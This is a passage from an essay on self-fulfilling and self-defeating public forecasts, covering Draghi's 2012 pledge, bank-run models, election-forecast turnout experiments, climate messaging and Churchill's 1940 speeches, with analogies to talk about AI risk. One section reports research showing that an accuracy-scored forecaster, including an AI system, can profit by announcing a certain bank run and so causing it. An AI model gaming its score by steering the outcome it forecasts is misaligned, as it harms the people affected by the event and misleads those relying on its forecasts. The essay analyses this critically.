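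*The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements* (2014), a conference version of the study, compares the announcements with other ECB measures, using the simpler method that doesn't remove the effect of economic news. It finds that the three OMT announcements lowered two-year yields by 1.99 percentage points in Italy and 2.34 in Spain. An earlier programme under which the ECB actually bought bonds had lowered them by 1.62 and 1.93 points. The ECB's "forward guidance", its statements about future policy, lowered both by only about a quarter of a point. So investors responded to a credible threat to buy bonds about as strongly as to actual buying, but they didn't respond strongly to everything the ECB said.

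The economist Jamus Lim raised several doubts when these results were presented. In *Discussion of: The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements* (Lim, 2014), he pointed out that 151 data series can't capture everything that moves a market, such as a politician's remark, so other causes may have been at work on the same days. He also noted that if investors expected the announcements, yields would have fallen beforehand, and the study would instead underestimate the effect.

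Lim was more sceptical about the wider economic benefits. Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza estimated that after three years the announcements would leave output 1.5 per cent higher in Italy and 2 per cent higher in Spain, with a probability of about 0.8 that the effect was positive. These figures assume that yields stayed lower for the whole three years, and Lim objected that even programmes with real purchases lose strength over time. Two of the three researchers worked at the ECB, but their method is standard, and the version published in a journal in 2016 reported the same fall of about 2 points.

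Lim called a programme that works without anyone using it "a central banker's fantasy come true", and wondered how "cheap talk" could have such strong effects. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and isn't bound by. Part of the answer is surely that Draghi did have something to lose. If yields had kept rising and the ECB had done nothing, he would have lost his credibility, which a central banker can't easily do without.

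### A curve with three accurate announcements

On the straight-line response curve, only one announcement is accurate. Runs need a different curve. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If *p* is the announced chance of a run, the chance after readers have reacted is

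*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

At 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 one of the brackets is zero, so *f*(*p*) equals *p*. These are the fixed points. Elsewhere the forecast misses:

| Announced chance of a run | Chance after readers react |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 |
| **0.10** | **0.10** |
| 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 |
| **0.60** | **0.60** |
| 0.70 | 0.72 |
| **0.90** | **0.90** |
| 1 | 0.95 |

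Suppose the newspaper publishes the updated chance each morning and readers react again. If the chance starts at 0.50, it falls to 0.48 after one round and to about 0.12 after ten. If it starts at 0.70, it climbs to about 0.88. Panic and calm each sustain themselves, and the tipping point between them is 0.60.

The slope of the curve explains this, because at a fixed point it is the factor by which a small error grows or shrinks in each round. At 0.1 the slope is 1 − 1.5 × (0.1 − 0.6) × (0.1 − 0.9), which is 0.4, so an error shrinks to 40 per cent of its size and the forecast settles back. At 0.9 the slope is 0.64, so errors shrink more slowly, but this fixed point is also stable. The middle fixed point, 0.6, is unstable because the slope there is 1.225, so every small error grows by more than a fifth and the forecast drifts away.

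Nobody has fitted this curve to the euro crisis, but it helps to explain how a few words could have had such large effects. If investors were stuck near 0.9, Draghi only had to get them below 0.6, and their reactions to one another would then bring them down further. He didn't have to persuade them that the euro was safe. A weaker statement that brought them down only to 0.7 would have given a few days' relief before the panic returned.

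On the curve, unlike on the straight line, an optimistic statement can also be honest. A speaker who says "the chance of a run is 0.1" is telling the truth, even though the chance would have been 0.9 if he had said 0.9. He can believe what he says, because he expects the chance to be 0.1 once he has spoken. Merton's prophecies started from a false belief, but here either belief is true while people hold it.

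All this assumes that readers trust the newspaper. If nobody did, the chance of a run would be the same whatever it printed, and the curve would be flat. So the shape of the curve depends on who is speaking as well as on the bank.

### Choosing among accurate announcements

The question of whether a public forecast can survive its own publication goes back to two papers of 1954, which Grant Reaber recounts in *Rational Feedback*. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether anyone could correctly predict an election, or some other social event, in public if the prediction might change the result. Herbert Simon answered that it should normally be possible. His argument uses a theorem about fixed points, but for a single number a simpler version is enough:

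1. If the forecaster announces 0, the resulting chance can't be lower than 0.
2. If the forecaster announces 1, the resulting chance can't be higher than 1.
3. So the response curve starts on or above the line where announced and resulting chances are equal, and ends on or below it.
4. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet that line somewhere, and an announcement made there is accurate.

Step 4 fails if people react abruptly. If depositors all run when the announced chance of a run is at least 0.5, and all stay put when it is lower, only announcements of 0 and 1 are accurate. If they react the other way round, no announcement is accurate. Simon thought reactions would usually be smooth enough, which seems reasonable for large crowds, since their members don't all change their minds at the same number.

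Reaber applies the idea to private beliefs. Suppose you are about to ask a classmate, Laila, for a date. She can tell from your manner how likely you think she is to say yes, and this affects her answer. If your credence is 0.8 but you know that a credence of 0.8 makes the chance 0.5, you are irrational, because you know your credence is wrong. A rational credence must therefore be a fixed point, meaning that it equals the chance it produces. The argument assumes that you know exactly what your credence is and how it affects the chance, which people seldom do. But it explains what was wrong with the over-confident climber, whose credence of 0.9 gave him a chance of 0.6.

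When there are several fixed points, rationality does not seem to determine which one to choose. Reaber considers rules such as picking the one nearest to 0.5, but finds that they produce ties and conflict with learning from experience. He concludes that Velleman's permissive view was closer to the truth than most philosophers think.

Reaber says that an honest public forecaster who wants a candidate to win should presumably announce the highest fixed point for that candidate, unless keeping quiet would help even more. In the bank example, the hoped-for outcome is survival, and its fixed points are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The forecaster should therefore announce a 0.9 chance of survival, which is the same as a 0.1 chance of a run. He may choose among accurate forecasts for their effects, but 0.99 is not one of them, even if it sounds more reassuring.

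### Forecasters who are paid for accuracy

Leaving the announcement to someone who cares only about being right is not necessarily safer. Economists and statisticians reward such forecasters with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster who can't influence the outcome the best expected score for stating his real credence. When forecasts do influence the outcome, the rule no longer reliably rewards accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the response curve is smooth and drawn at random from a reasonably broad range, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, apart from forecasts of complete certainty. As with Chan's forecaster, a more predictable outcome earns a better score.

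On the bank-run curve, a forecaster who wants the best score has an incentive to cause a run. Suppose his penalty is the square of his error. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both accurate once announced, and each has an expected penalty of 0.09, so even a forecaster limited to accurate forecasts has no reason to prefer calm to panic. But if he announces that a run is certain, the chance of one rises to 0.946 and his expected penalty falls to 0.054, the lowest he can get.

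The errors can be large. For yes-or-no forecasts on a straight-line curve, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst error is half the slope, as long as the slope is no more than 0.5. A slope of 0.3 therefore allows an error of up to 15 percentage points, and Chan's forecaster was off by 14. They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated response functions. The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced and real probabilities, was 0.10, and in a quarter of the runs it exceeded 0.138. These are toy models, but they count against the idea that forecasters who seek accuracy are automatically honest.

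Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets do better in that they end up close to a fixed point when each trader is small, because no single trader can profit much by moving the outcome. If bond markets behave similarly, prices in July 2012 may have been an accurate forecast of a panic they were helping to cause. Thousands of well-informed investors could all have been right and still have needed a large actor to move them to the other fixed point.

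### What the statement needed in order to work

Three things made Draghi's statement work:

1. The outcome depended mostly on what investors expected of one another. Spain and Italy had real economic troubles, but they could carry their debts at ordinary interest rates and perhaps not at panic rates.
2. The speaker had the means to act. The ECB creates euros, so it can't run out of them while buying bonds priced in euros.
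3. Listeners knew this. They doubted whether the ECB was willing and legally able to act, and the speech addressed those doubts directly.

The statement mostly passes the disclosure test because of the third condition. Everyone in the room could see that Draghi wanted to stop the panic, and he told them, "I do not think we are unbiased observers". His motive did not weaken the statement, because a central bank that badly wants to save its currency is more likely to use its powers. The introduction to the IMF's *Peter Praet revisits the ECB's unconventional monetary policy response* (2019), an interview with the ECB's former chief economist, openly describes the pledge as a way to quell market panic and give policymakers time.

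Draghi is harder to defend on the missing plan. By saying that "the ECB" was ready, he implied that his colleagues stood behind him, but he had not asked them. Yields might have fallen less if investors had known this. He may have been confident that the council would follow, in which case he took a risk with other people's authority and succeeded. But this was the one part of the statement that listeners couldn't check, and it is hard to call it fully candid.

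People who speak about AI are in a weaker position on all three counts. On expectations, announcements that humanity's chance of averting catastrophe is 0.2 and that it is 0.9 could both be accurate only if switching from the first to the second raised the real chance by 70 percentage points. The curve would need an average slope of 1 between them, whereas the illustrative straight line had a slope of 0.3. An effect that large is plausible in a run, because each sale causes others. In technical alignment, a method that fails to control a system will keep failing no matter how many people believe in it. An agreement among rival developers to slow down is more like a run, because it rests on trust, as Haggstrom noted.

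A scientist who says that humanity will solve alignment knows things the public doesn't, and her forecast may be excellent evidence. But she can't make it come true if progress stalls. She can promise to work on the problem or to publish what she finds, which is a much smaller commitment than "whatever it takes". A campaigner has even less control over the result, although he may persuade legislators who have some. When either of them says that current efforts "will be enough", they repeat Draghi's prediction without the commitment that gave investors a reason to believe it.

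The head of an AI company comes closest. She can decide what her company builds and releases, and how much it spends on safety. But she can't decide what her competitors release, whereas no rival central bank could issue euros. A large budget also doesn't guarantee that she can solve an open research problem, while a central bank that issues euros can always use them to buy bonds. Listeners also have trouble telling whether she means what she says, because she has much the same financial reason as Huang to sound confident. They would more easily believe a promise to delay a release until outside inspectors have approved it than a forecast that everything will turn out well, and she could make that promise without pretending to know how likely a good outcome is.

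## Election forecasts and climate messages: when confidence lowers effort

Draghi's confidence could spread because an investor who expects others to hold their Spanish bonds has a reason to hold hers. Confidence can have the opposite effect in an election, since a voter may stay at home if she expects others to elect her candidate. In 2016 forecasters gave Hillary Clinton between a 70 and a 99 per cent chance of becoming US president, and she lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each. If confident forecasts kept enough of her supporters at home, they were self-defeating. Predicting that an AI catastrophe will be averted could likewise lower effort, even when the aim is to raise it.

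In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) ran two experiments to test whether forecasts discourage people from voting. In their *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"*, they quote Clinton recalling what people told her after the election: "I'm so sorry I didn't vote. I didn't think you needed me." They add that their work can't settle whether forecasts decided the result.

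### One forecast, two readings

Newspapers traditionally report a candidate's expected share of the vote, with a margin of error. Forecasting sites also publish the candidate's chance of winning, which is usually much further from 50 per cent. In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman gives the example of a candidate with 52 per cent in the polls and a standard error (the typical size of a miss) of 2 points. Reporters would once have called this a statistical dead heat. She loses only if the polls overstate her support by more than one standard error, which happens about 16 per cent of the time, so her chance of winning the popular vote is about 84 per cent.

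In the first experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race in which candidate A shared most of their views. Some saw A's expected vote share, some saw A's chance of winning, and some saw both. They then gave their own estimates of each. In the version most favourable to A, an expected 55 per cent of the vote corresponded to an 87 per cent chance of winning:

| What respondents saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they expected |
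|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

Both rows describe the same race. People who saw the 87 per cent chance of winning expected a landslide, yet they put A's chance of winning at only 70 per cent. Many seem to have confused vote share with the chance of winning, since 38 per cent of all respondents gave the same number for both. Across all versions of the race, people who saw a chance of winning were about 7 per cent more certain of who would win than people who saw a vote share.

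A forecaster can deceive people without saying anything false. Someone who correctly gives success an 87 per cent chance may leave listeners thinking it will come easily.

### Paying a dollar to vote

About 93 per cent of respondents said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. People can say they will vote without giving anything up, so the researchers designed a second experiment in which voting cost money.

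The researchers gave each of 1,171 people $15 and assigned them anew to one of two teams in each of five rounds. Players could pay $1 to vote, which they understood would raise their team's chance of winning. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, they saw a forecast of the vote share and of their team's chance of winning. The researchers had actually drawn both numbers at random, so any link between forecast and voting was caused by the forecast.

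Voting fell as the announced chance of winning moved away from even odds. It was 3.4 percentage points lower when the odds were 20 points from even, and 6.9 points lower when they were 40 points away. Differences in vote share had no detectable effect. Westwood and colleagues also found no evidence that the drop in voting differed between players whose team was likely to win and players whose team was likely to lose.

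This supports part of what Tristan Harris says about fatalism, since hopeless odds did reduce effort. But it also suggests that projecting confidence can reduce effort. If people worked on AI risk the way these players voted, a speaker who announced a 0.90 chance of success instead of 0.20 would lower effort by about 1.7 percentage points, because 0.90 is 40 points from even and 0.20 is only 30. Replacing 0.20 with 0.50 would raise effort by about 5 points.

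The players weren't calculating very carefully. A decisive vote was worth $4, the difference between losing $2 and gaining $2, so a player trying to maximize her winnings should have paid the dollar to vote only if her vote had more than a one-in-four chance of deciding the round. Players voted over a much wider range of odds than that. In follow-up experiments, telling them that their group had as few as four or as many as about 500 members made no detectable difference. They seem to have judged only roughly whether their vote might matter, and to have decided it wouldn't when the result looked settled.

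Studies of real elections have found similar effects. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories that used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had come out. It found that the early news lowered turnout by 12 percentage points. Telling voters by telephone that a race is close has raised turnout among those reached, though postcards with the same message have had no effect.

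### Did forecasts change the result in 2016?

Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, said that the paper should never have been published. He argued that its first experiment contradicts the theory, because it found that people who see probabilities are *under*confident. He has a point, since people who saw an 87 per cent chance of winning put it at 70. But the same people overestimated the margin of victory, and the political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested that turnout depends on whether a race feels like a toss-up. That would reconcile the two findings, although Silver replied that the experiment hadn't tested this idea.

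Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, agreed that people misread probabilities but doubted that this affects turnout. Four of their studies, with 854 people in all, found no significant effect on intentions to vote. Messing and his co-authors answered that it is easy to say you intend to vote, as their own figure of 93 per cent showed. Urminsky also argued that people misread the odds only slightly in close races, where a few abstentions could matter, and much more in lopsided ones. Gelman thought the null result was too noisy to learn much from, and said he didn't know whether forecasts can swing an election.

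A further difficulty with blaming the forecasts is that turnout falling by the same percentage on both sides wouldn't change the winner. Suppose 1,000 people in a close state would vote, 505 of them for the favourite. If turnout falls by 3.4 per cent on both sides, she still wins, by 488 votes to 478. If it falls only among her supporters, she loses by 488 to 495. In the game, effort fell equally on both sides, so forecasts could have hurt Clinton only if her supporters saw or believed more of them. Westwood and colleagues argue that they did, because the audiences of forecasting sites leaned left and more than 30 per cent of Democrats in a national survey expected a comfortable win. Their argument is reasonable, but it rests on correlations.

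In preventing a catastrophe, there may be no opposing side that relaxes at the same time. If good news about AI makes safety researchers and legislators work less hard, the technical problem remains just as difficult.

The confidence of a few officials may also have mattered more than that of any number of voters. James Comey, then director of the FBI, later said he was certain Clinton would win and so felt obliged to tell Congress that he was reopening the investigation into her e-mails. The same confidence reportedly contributed to the Obama administration's muted response to Russian interference. Similarly, a regulator who feels sure that AI companies will solve their safety problems might put off a decision she would otherwise make now.

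### Good news about the climate

Climate campaigners have argued for years over whether hopeful news makes people try harder. Hornsey and Fielding (2016) tested this in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, using the news that global carbon emissions had not grown in 2014, for the first time in 40 years. The 431 participants received an optimistic message stressing that emissions had stopped growing, a pessimistic one pointing out that they had once again failed to fall, or a neutral one.

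People who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to act than those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic message also did not make people feel more capable of doing something about the problem, although its supporters would have predicted that it would.

The claim in the paper's subtitle, that focusing on progress "weakens mitigation motivation", is stronger than the result. The two researchers call the effect small in a passage of their discussion that appears in a forum thread started by GliderGuider (2016). The pessimistic message raised motivation a little, and they add that the optimistic message didn't differ significantly from the neutral one.

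Even this finding may partly reflect the method. In *Good news about good news?*, Chiancone, Chugh and colleagues (2024) point out that Hornsey and Fielding asked people how the message had affected them, which invites the answer the researcher seems to want. To avoid this, Chiancone and colleagues gave 2,001 Americans a quiz on climate facts, then told a random selection of them some of the right answers. The answers were that US emissions had fallen by about 15 per cent since 2007, the cost of building large solar plants had dropped by around 80 per cent in ten years, and wind and solar employed four times as many Americans as coal. Most people had underestimated all three kinds of progress.

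The good news had no average effect on worry, willingness to pay taxes, support for green policy, or how much of a possible $100 prize people would donate to a climate group. The most pessimistic respondents gave about $3.42 less for each extra piece of good news, but this result didn't pass the test the researchers had set in advance and, with so many comparisons, could easily be chance.

The facts didn't make people any more confident that the world would halve its emissions by 2050. This is the most telling result for premise 3 of the defence, that confident statements strengthen belief in success, because if surprising and true facts can't shift that belief, an optimistic speech may not either. Chiancone and colleagues never managed to change people's belief that climate change is tractable, so they regard it as an open question whether that belief makes people act.

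Some results favour hopeful messages. Chiancone and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dasandi and others in which people in the United States, Britain and China said that messages about opportunities would influence them more than messages about threats, though people may be poor judges of this. Researchers who compared many climate messages report in Scientific American that gloomy ones reduced the effort people put into planting trees.

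More recent experiments suggest that other things may matter more than the level of optimism. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people. Stressing the impact of people's actions convinced them that they had more impact but didn't consistently move them to act. Haan, Heursen and colleagues (2025), in *Public Appeals and Collective Crisis Mitigation*, found that public appeals raised contributions to a shared effort by about 20 per cent whether their tone was positive or negative. If that holds more widely, a leader can ask for help without sounding hopeful and still get as much of it.

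These experiments weren't about AI, and they may be a poor guide to it. American opinion on climate change has hardened along party lines over decades, and beliefs about AI may be easier to shift. A good experiment on the defence would first have to show that a message changed people's estimate of the chance of averting catastrophe, which Chiancone and colleagues couldn't do for climate change. It would then have to measure how much money or time people give, because nearly everyone will say they intend to help.

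### When other people's effort replaces yours

A simple model by Chiancone and colleagues explains why good news can lead people to contribute more or less. Suppose a shared project brings you a benefit *B* if it succeeds, contributing costs you *c*, and your contribution raises the chance of success by *δ*. Contributing is worthwhile if *δB* is greater than *c*. Good news can raise or lower *δ* without changing *B* or *c*.

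Economists call two people's contributions substitutes when one makes the other less useful, and complements when one makes the other more useful. Suppose you and two neighbours will each gain $100 if your street stays dry, and helping costs $20, so you should help only if *δ* is above 0.20. If the street has a blocked drain that any one of you could clear, your work matters only if both of the others do nothing. If it needs a flood wall with one stretch across each garden, your stretch is useless unless both of the others build theirs. Other jobs fall between these extremes, such as moving a heavy pump that takes two people.

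The table shows *δ* for each job, depending on how likely you think each of the other two is to help:

| Job | Others help with chance 0.1 | Others help with chance 0.5 | Others help with chance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain: one person is enough | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Pump: two people needed | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Wall: all three needed | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

In the drain case, good news that raises your estimate from 0.5 to 0.9 makes you stay indoors. In the wall case, a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 gets you to start building. The pump case is like voting in Westwood's game, because helping makes sense when the outcome is in doubt but not when success or failure looks settled.

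Raising people's confidence from 0.1 to 0.5 gives them reason to help with the pump and the wall, and deters nobody from helping with the drain. Raising it further to 0.9 recruits nobody, since anyone who should build the wall at 0.9 should already build it at 0.5, and it loses helpers for the pump and the drain. So in this example, talking people out of despair helps, but talking them into near-certainty does harm. If helping cost more than $25, though, people would need better than even odds to build the wall, and a confident speech would do some good.

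A neighbour who stays indoors and leaves the drain to others may have worked out the odds correctly, unlike Price's over-confident student, who wrongly believes that expecting success is enough. But if all three neighbours hear the same good news, each expects the others to clear the drain, so nobody does and the street floods.

Work on AI contains all three kinds of job. A safety technique that any laboratory can copy needs only one inventor, so people who are confident that somebody will find it are less inclined to look for it themselves. An agreement that a single defector can wreck is more like the wall. Campaigning for a law is probably like the pump. Speakers who tell a general audience that humanity will succeed reach people doing all three.

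### An announcement that pulls towards even odds

Chan models the self-defeating case with a second response curve, on which forecasts close to 0 or 1 drag the outcome back towards even odds. His example is an election in which voters hear that their candidate is nearly certain to win and don't turn up. The strength of the drag is

*w* = 4 × (announced chance − 0.5)²

which is 0 when the announced chance is 0.5 and 1 when it is 0 or 1. Then

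chance after the statement = *w* × 0.5 + (1 − *w*) × original chance

Suppose the original chance of success is 0.70 and a speaker announces 0.90. Then *w* is 4 × 0.4², or 0.64, and the chance after the statement is 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.70, which is about 0.57. The speaker has overstated the chance by 33 points and also made success less likely. Here are some other announcements for the same original chance:

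| Announced chance | Chance after the statement |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

The original forecast of 0.70 isn't quite accurate once announced, because announcing it lowers the chance of success by about 3 points. The fixed point, where the forecast matches the chance that results from announcing it, is roughly 0.675. On this curve, a speaker who cared only about success would announce 0.50, which understates the chance by 20 points but keeps everyone working. Chan's score-seeking forecaster also shades his forecast downwards, to about 0.65.

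If the original chance is 0.20, announcing either 0.90 or 0.10 raises it to 0.39, because *w* depends only on the announcement's distance from 0.5. The pessimistic announcement therefore helps as much as the confident one, with a much smaller misstatement. This makes some sense in an election, because the front-runner's supporters relax when they hear that the underdog has little chance. An AI catastrophe has no such supporters, so a gloomy forecast would have to improve the chance of averting it by alarming people into action.

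It would be hard to tell if a speaker had deliberately raised or lowered the probability they gave. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood argue, in a paper that Gelman discusses in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), that presidential elections are too rare to show whether forecasters are any good. The problem is worse for AI catastrophe, since nobody will ever have a track record of forecasting it.

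### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast of disaster can also defeat itself, which is usually welcome. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Stefan Schubert (2016) argues that people often predict catastrophes because they underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them. He calls this sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert revolution, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

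Schubert suggests two causes. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it, and people also blur the difference between predicting a disaster and warning of what will happen *unless* someone acts. He thinks a flat prediction may be more effective than a warning, because everyone knows that somebody will act, so a warning about what would happen if nobody did is easy to dismiss. The prediction then proves false because it frightens people into preventing the disaster.

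This gives some reason to think that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too gloomy, but Schubert cautions against relaxing, since optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating. His examples are also weaker evidence than they seem, because when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, we often can't tell whether the warning worked or there was never much danger. One reader objected that we would need a representative sample of warnings, including those that people ignored. Another listed disasters that people had time to avoid and didn't, such as the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis.

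Schubert replied by listing conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The danger may arrive too fast, be hard to observe, or seem less pressing than other concerns. Conflict or free-riding may stop people from cooperating, and the problem may be technically harder than it looked. He named advanced AI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe. AI could easily meet two more of the conditions, through rivalry between developers and the difficulty of alignment, so the record of averted disasters offers limited reassurance about AI.

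Exaggerating a danger to make people act is no more honest than exaggerating the chance of success, and it fails the disclosure test in the same way. A scientist who announces an 80 per cent chance of disaster, but privately expects the announcement to lower that chance to 30 per cent, is telling people something she doesn't believe. She could avoid this by giving two estimates, one for if people act and one for if they don't.

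According to *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a post on the blog Unfolding Atlas, climate scientists tend to make more cautious claims in their papers than in the popular media because they worry that a forecast which allowed for society's response would weaken that response. But anyone can read both, and readers who notice the difference have good reason to discount what the scientists say in later interviews.

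## Churchill in 1940: public resolve and private doubt

Defenders of confident speech often cite Winston Churchill, who became British prime minister on 10 May 1940, the day Germany attacked in the west. Within six weeks France had collapsed and Britain was fighting on without a major ally. Churchill told the British they would never surrender, though he had private doubts, and five years later they were on the winning side. Perhaps, then, a scientist who privately doubts that humanity can control AI is also justified in sounding confident.

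Whether the comparison works depends on what Churchill thought of Britain's chances and what he claimed in public. His famous speeches contain few sentences that he probably disbelieved, although the historian Max Hastings (2011), in *Max's Lecture on Finest Years*, remarks that "1940 was a bad year for telling the truth".

### What he thought of Britain's chances

Churchill kept no diary, because he thought it would expose his follies and inconsistencies. He also hid a good deal in his memoirs. The Museum of the Prime Minister's *The Cabinet Crisis, May 1940* recounts that ministers spent three days in late May discussing whether to end the war. Yet Churchill claimed in *Their Finest Hour* (1949) that the War Cabinet's agenda had never included "the supreme question of whether we should fight on alone". The biographer Roy Jenkins, quoted by the International Churchill Society (2016), called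 this a "breathtakingly bland piece of misinformation".

The better evidence comes from official papers and from people who were present. On 19 May the head of the army told Anthony Eden, the war secretary, that this was the end of the British Empire. The same day Churchill said to Eden, "About time number 17 turned up, isn't it?" The two men had twice won on that number at roulette in Cannes. A single number comes up about once in 37 spins, but Churchill was joking with a worried colleague, so we can't infer from the remark how likely he thought success was.

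Churchill's bleakest reported remark dates from 12 June, when he told General Ismay, his chief staff officer, "You and I will be dead in three months' time." The remark presumably reached historians through Ismay, who saw Churchill daily, according to the Hoover Institution. Aspects describes Ismay as a great admirer who kept Churchill's flaws almost entirely out of his memoirs, so he had little reason to invent a moment of despair. Still, Churchill may not have been predicting defeat, since both men could have died in an invasion that failed.

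The Churchill specialist Richard Langworth writes in *Churchill Clairvoyant, 1891* that Churchill warned President Roosevelt that the Germans might invade Britain and install a puppet government, perhaps under the fascist Oswald Mosley. Churchill certainly thought defeat was possible, but he also wanted American destroyers and so had good reason to stress the danger.

The other example comes from the diary of Neville Chamberlain, Churchill's predecessor, who had stayed on in the War Cabinet. It records Churchill saying that he would "jump at the chance" to get out of the jam by giving up Malta, Gibraltar and some African colonies. Chamberlain wrote this at the time, so Churchill very probably said something like it. *Why Churchill Considered Negotiating With Germany In 1940* (Thompson, 2004) presents documents that the historian David Reynolds found as evidence that Churchill seriously considered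 talks. But Langworth says most historians think Churchill was humouring his foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, who wanted to explore terms. Even if Churchill meant the remark, it shows what he would have given up for peace and very little about how likely he thought defeat was.

Other evidence suggests Churchill was fairly hopeful about survival. Reynolds told Rees, in *Churchill's impact*, that Churchill wasn't really afraid of invasion in 1940 and worried more that Germany would cut the sea lanes and starve the country. The heads of the armed services also thought Britain could hold out, provided its aircraft factories withstood bombing and kept the air force superior. But *To Continue Alone?*, a study of the Cabinet's records, points out that Churchill had put a loaded question to them. He had asked about terms that would leave Britain "entirely at the mercy of Germany", and had supplied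 one of the main arguments for fighting on.

This evidence conflicts less if we separate survival from victory. Hastings argues that Britain could not win unless the United States joined the war, which remained unlikely, and that Churchill knew this as well as anyone. Most plausibly, Churchill thought Britain would probably survive the summer, doubted it on his worst days, and saw no way to win without the Americans.

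### Why he didn't need good odds

Churchill could favour fighting on even if he thought the odds were poor. According to *To Continue Alone?*, he preferred complete defeat to a compromise peace, which he believed would mean subjugation anyway. He also told colleagues that Britain would not get better terms by asking for peace immediately than by fighting on.

Suppose we score outcomes from 0 to 1, with 1 for keeping Britain's independence and 0.1 for defeat after a fight. If *h* is the chance of holding out and *v* is the value of a negotiated peace, fighting is better when

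*h* + 0.1 × (1 − *h*) > *v*

If Churchill put *v* at 0.15, he should have fought if the chance of success was above about 6 per cent. If Halifax put it at 0.5, his threshold would have been about 44 per cent. The two men could therefore have agreed that the chance was 30 per cent and still have quarrelled as they did.

So a leader who saw the choice as Churchill did had to convince people that the alternative was intolerable, and Churchill put a lot of effort into that in his speeches. Such a leader had no need to exaggerate the chance of success.

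### Predictions and commitments in the speeches

Predictions and commitments fail in different ways. If a forecaster says tomorrow will be dry and it rains, the mistake is in what he said, but if a friend promises to meet you and stays at home, her mistake is not coming. "We shall" can introduce either a prediction or a commitment, so we have to look at what follows it to tell which is meant.

Here are the main claims from Churchill's speeches to the House of Commons on 13 May, 4 June and 18 June. The last speech, *Their Finest Hour* (Churchill, 1940), shares its title with the memoir.

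| Speech | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | "We have before us an ordeal of the most grievous kind" | Danger |
| 13 May | The policy is "to wage war, by sea, land and air" | Commitment |
| 13 May | "without victory, there is no survival" | Conditional |
| 13 May | "I feel sure that our cause will not be suffered to fail among men" | Prediction |
| 4 June | "Wars are not won by evacuations" | Danger |
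| 4 June | Britain can defend itself "if all do their duty, if nothing is neglected" | Conditional |
| 4 June | "we shall fight on the beaches", "we shall never surrender" | Commitment |
| 4 June | He does "not for a moment believe" that the island will fall | Prediction |
| 18 June | The "Battle of Britain is about to begin" | Danger |
| 18 June | The service chiefs see "good and reasonable hopes of final victory" | Prediction |
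| 18 June | "If we can stand up to him, all Europe may be free" | Conditional |
| 18 June | If Britain fails, the world will sink into "a new dark age" | Conditional |

Churchill's passage about the beaches contains eleven clauses beginning "we shall", but he never says in them that Britain will win, though most people remember the passage as supremely confident. He lists where the British will fight: in France, at sea, in the air, on the beaches, on the landing grounds, in the fields and streets, and in the hills. The later places are further and further inland, in the order a retreating army would reach them. Churchill then explained what the Empire would do if the island fell. A man who thought invasion would probably succeed could have promised all of this sincerely.

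Churchill was just as careful on 4 June, when he said he had full confidence that Britain could defend itself *if* everybody did their duty and the government made the best arrangements. He then added, "At any rate, that is what we are going to try to do."

The ending of the 18 June speech, which Gilbert reproduces in *moving forward into broad, sunlit uplands*, doesn't predict victory either. Churchill says only that Europe "may" be free and the world "may" reach the sunlit uplands if Britain can stand up to Hitler, and that a new dark age will follow if it fails.

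### Sentences that claimed too much

A few of Churchill's sentences are harder to defend. On 4 June he said he did "not for a moment believe" the island would fall, which was too strong for someone who had recently warned Roosevelt about a puppet government. He made his remark to Ismay eight days later, though by then the news from France was even worse. The 13 May prediction is probably easier to defend, because more than a week later Churchill still believed the Allies could turn around the battle in France.

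On 18 June Churchill passed on the service chiefs' "reasonable hopes of final victory" without telling Parliament that victory depended on America entering the war. He also said that Hitler would have to break Britain "or lose the war". If Hastings is right about what Churchill knew, this left out the possibility that Britain would survive and Hitler would keep Europe. Churchill may have expected that Britain would eventually bring America into the war by holding out. If so, he didn't say it, and listeners who didn't share that expectation would have overestimated what survival could achieve.

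Churchill made his boldest prediction in private, telling French leaders in Paris on 31 May that he was "absolutely convinced we had only to carry on the fight to conquer". He wanted to keep France in the war, but it stopped fighting within a month. Marshal Pétain, who had looked detached and sombre throughout the meeting, became head of the government that asked for an armistice.

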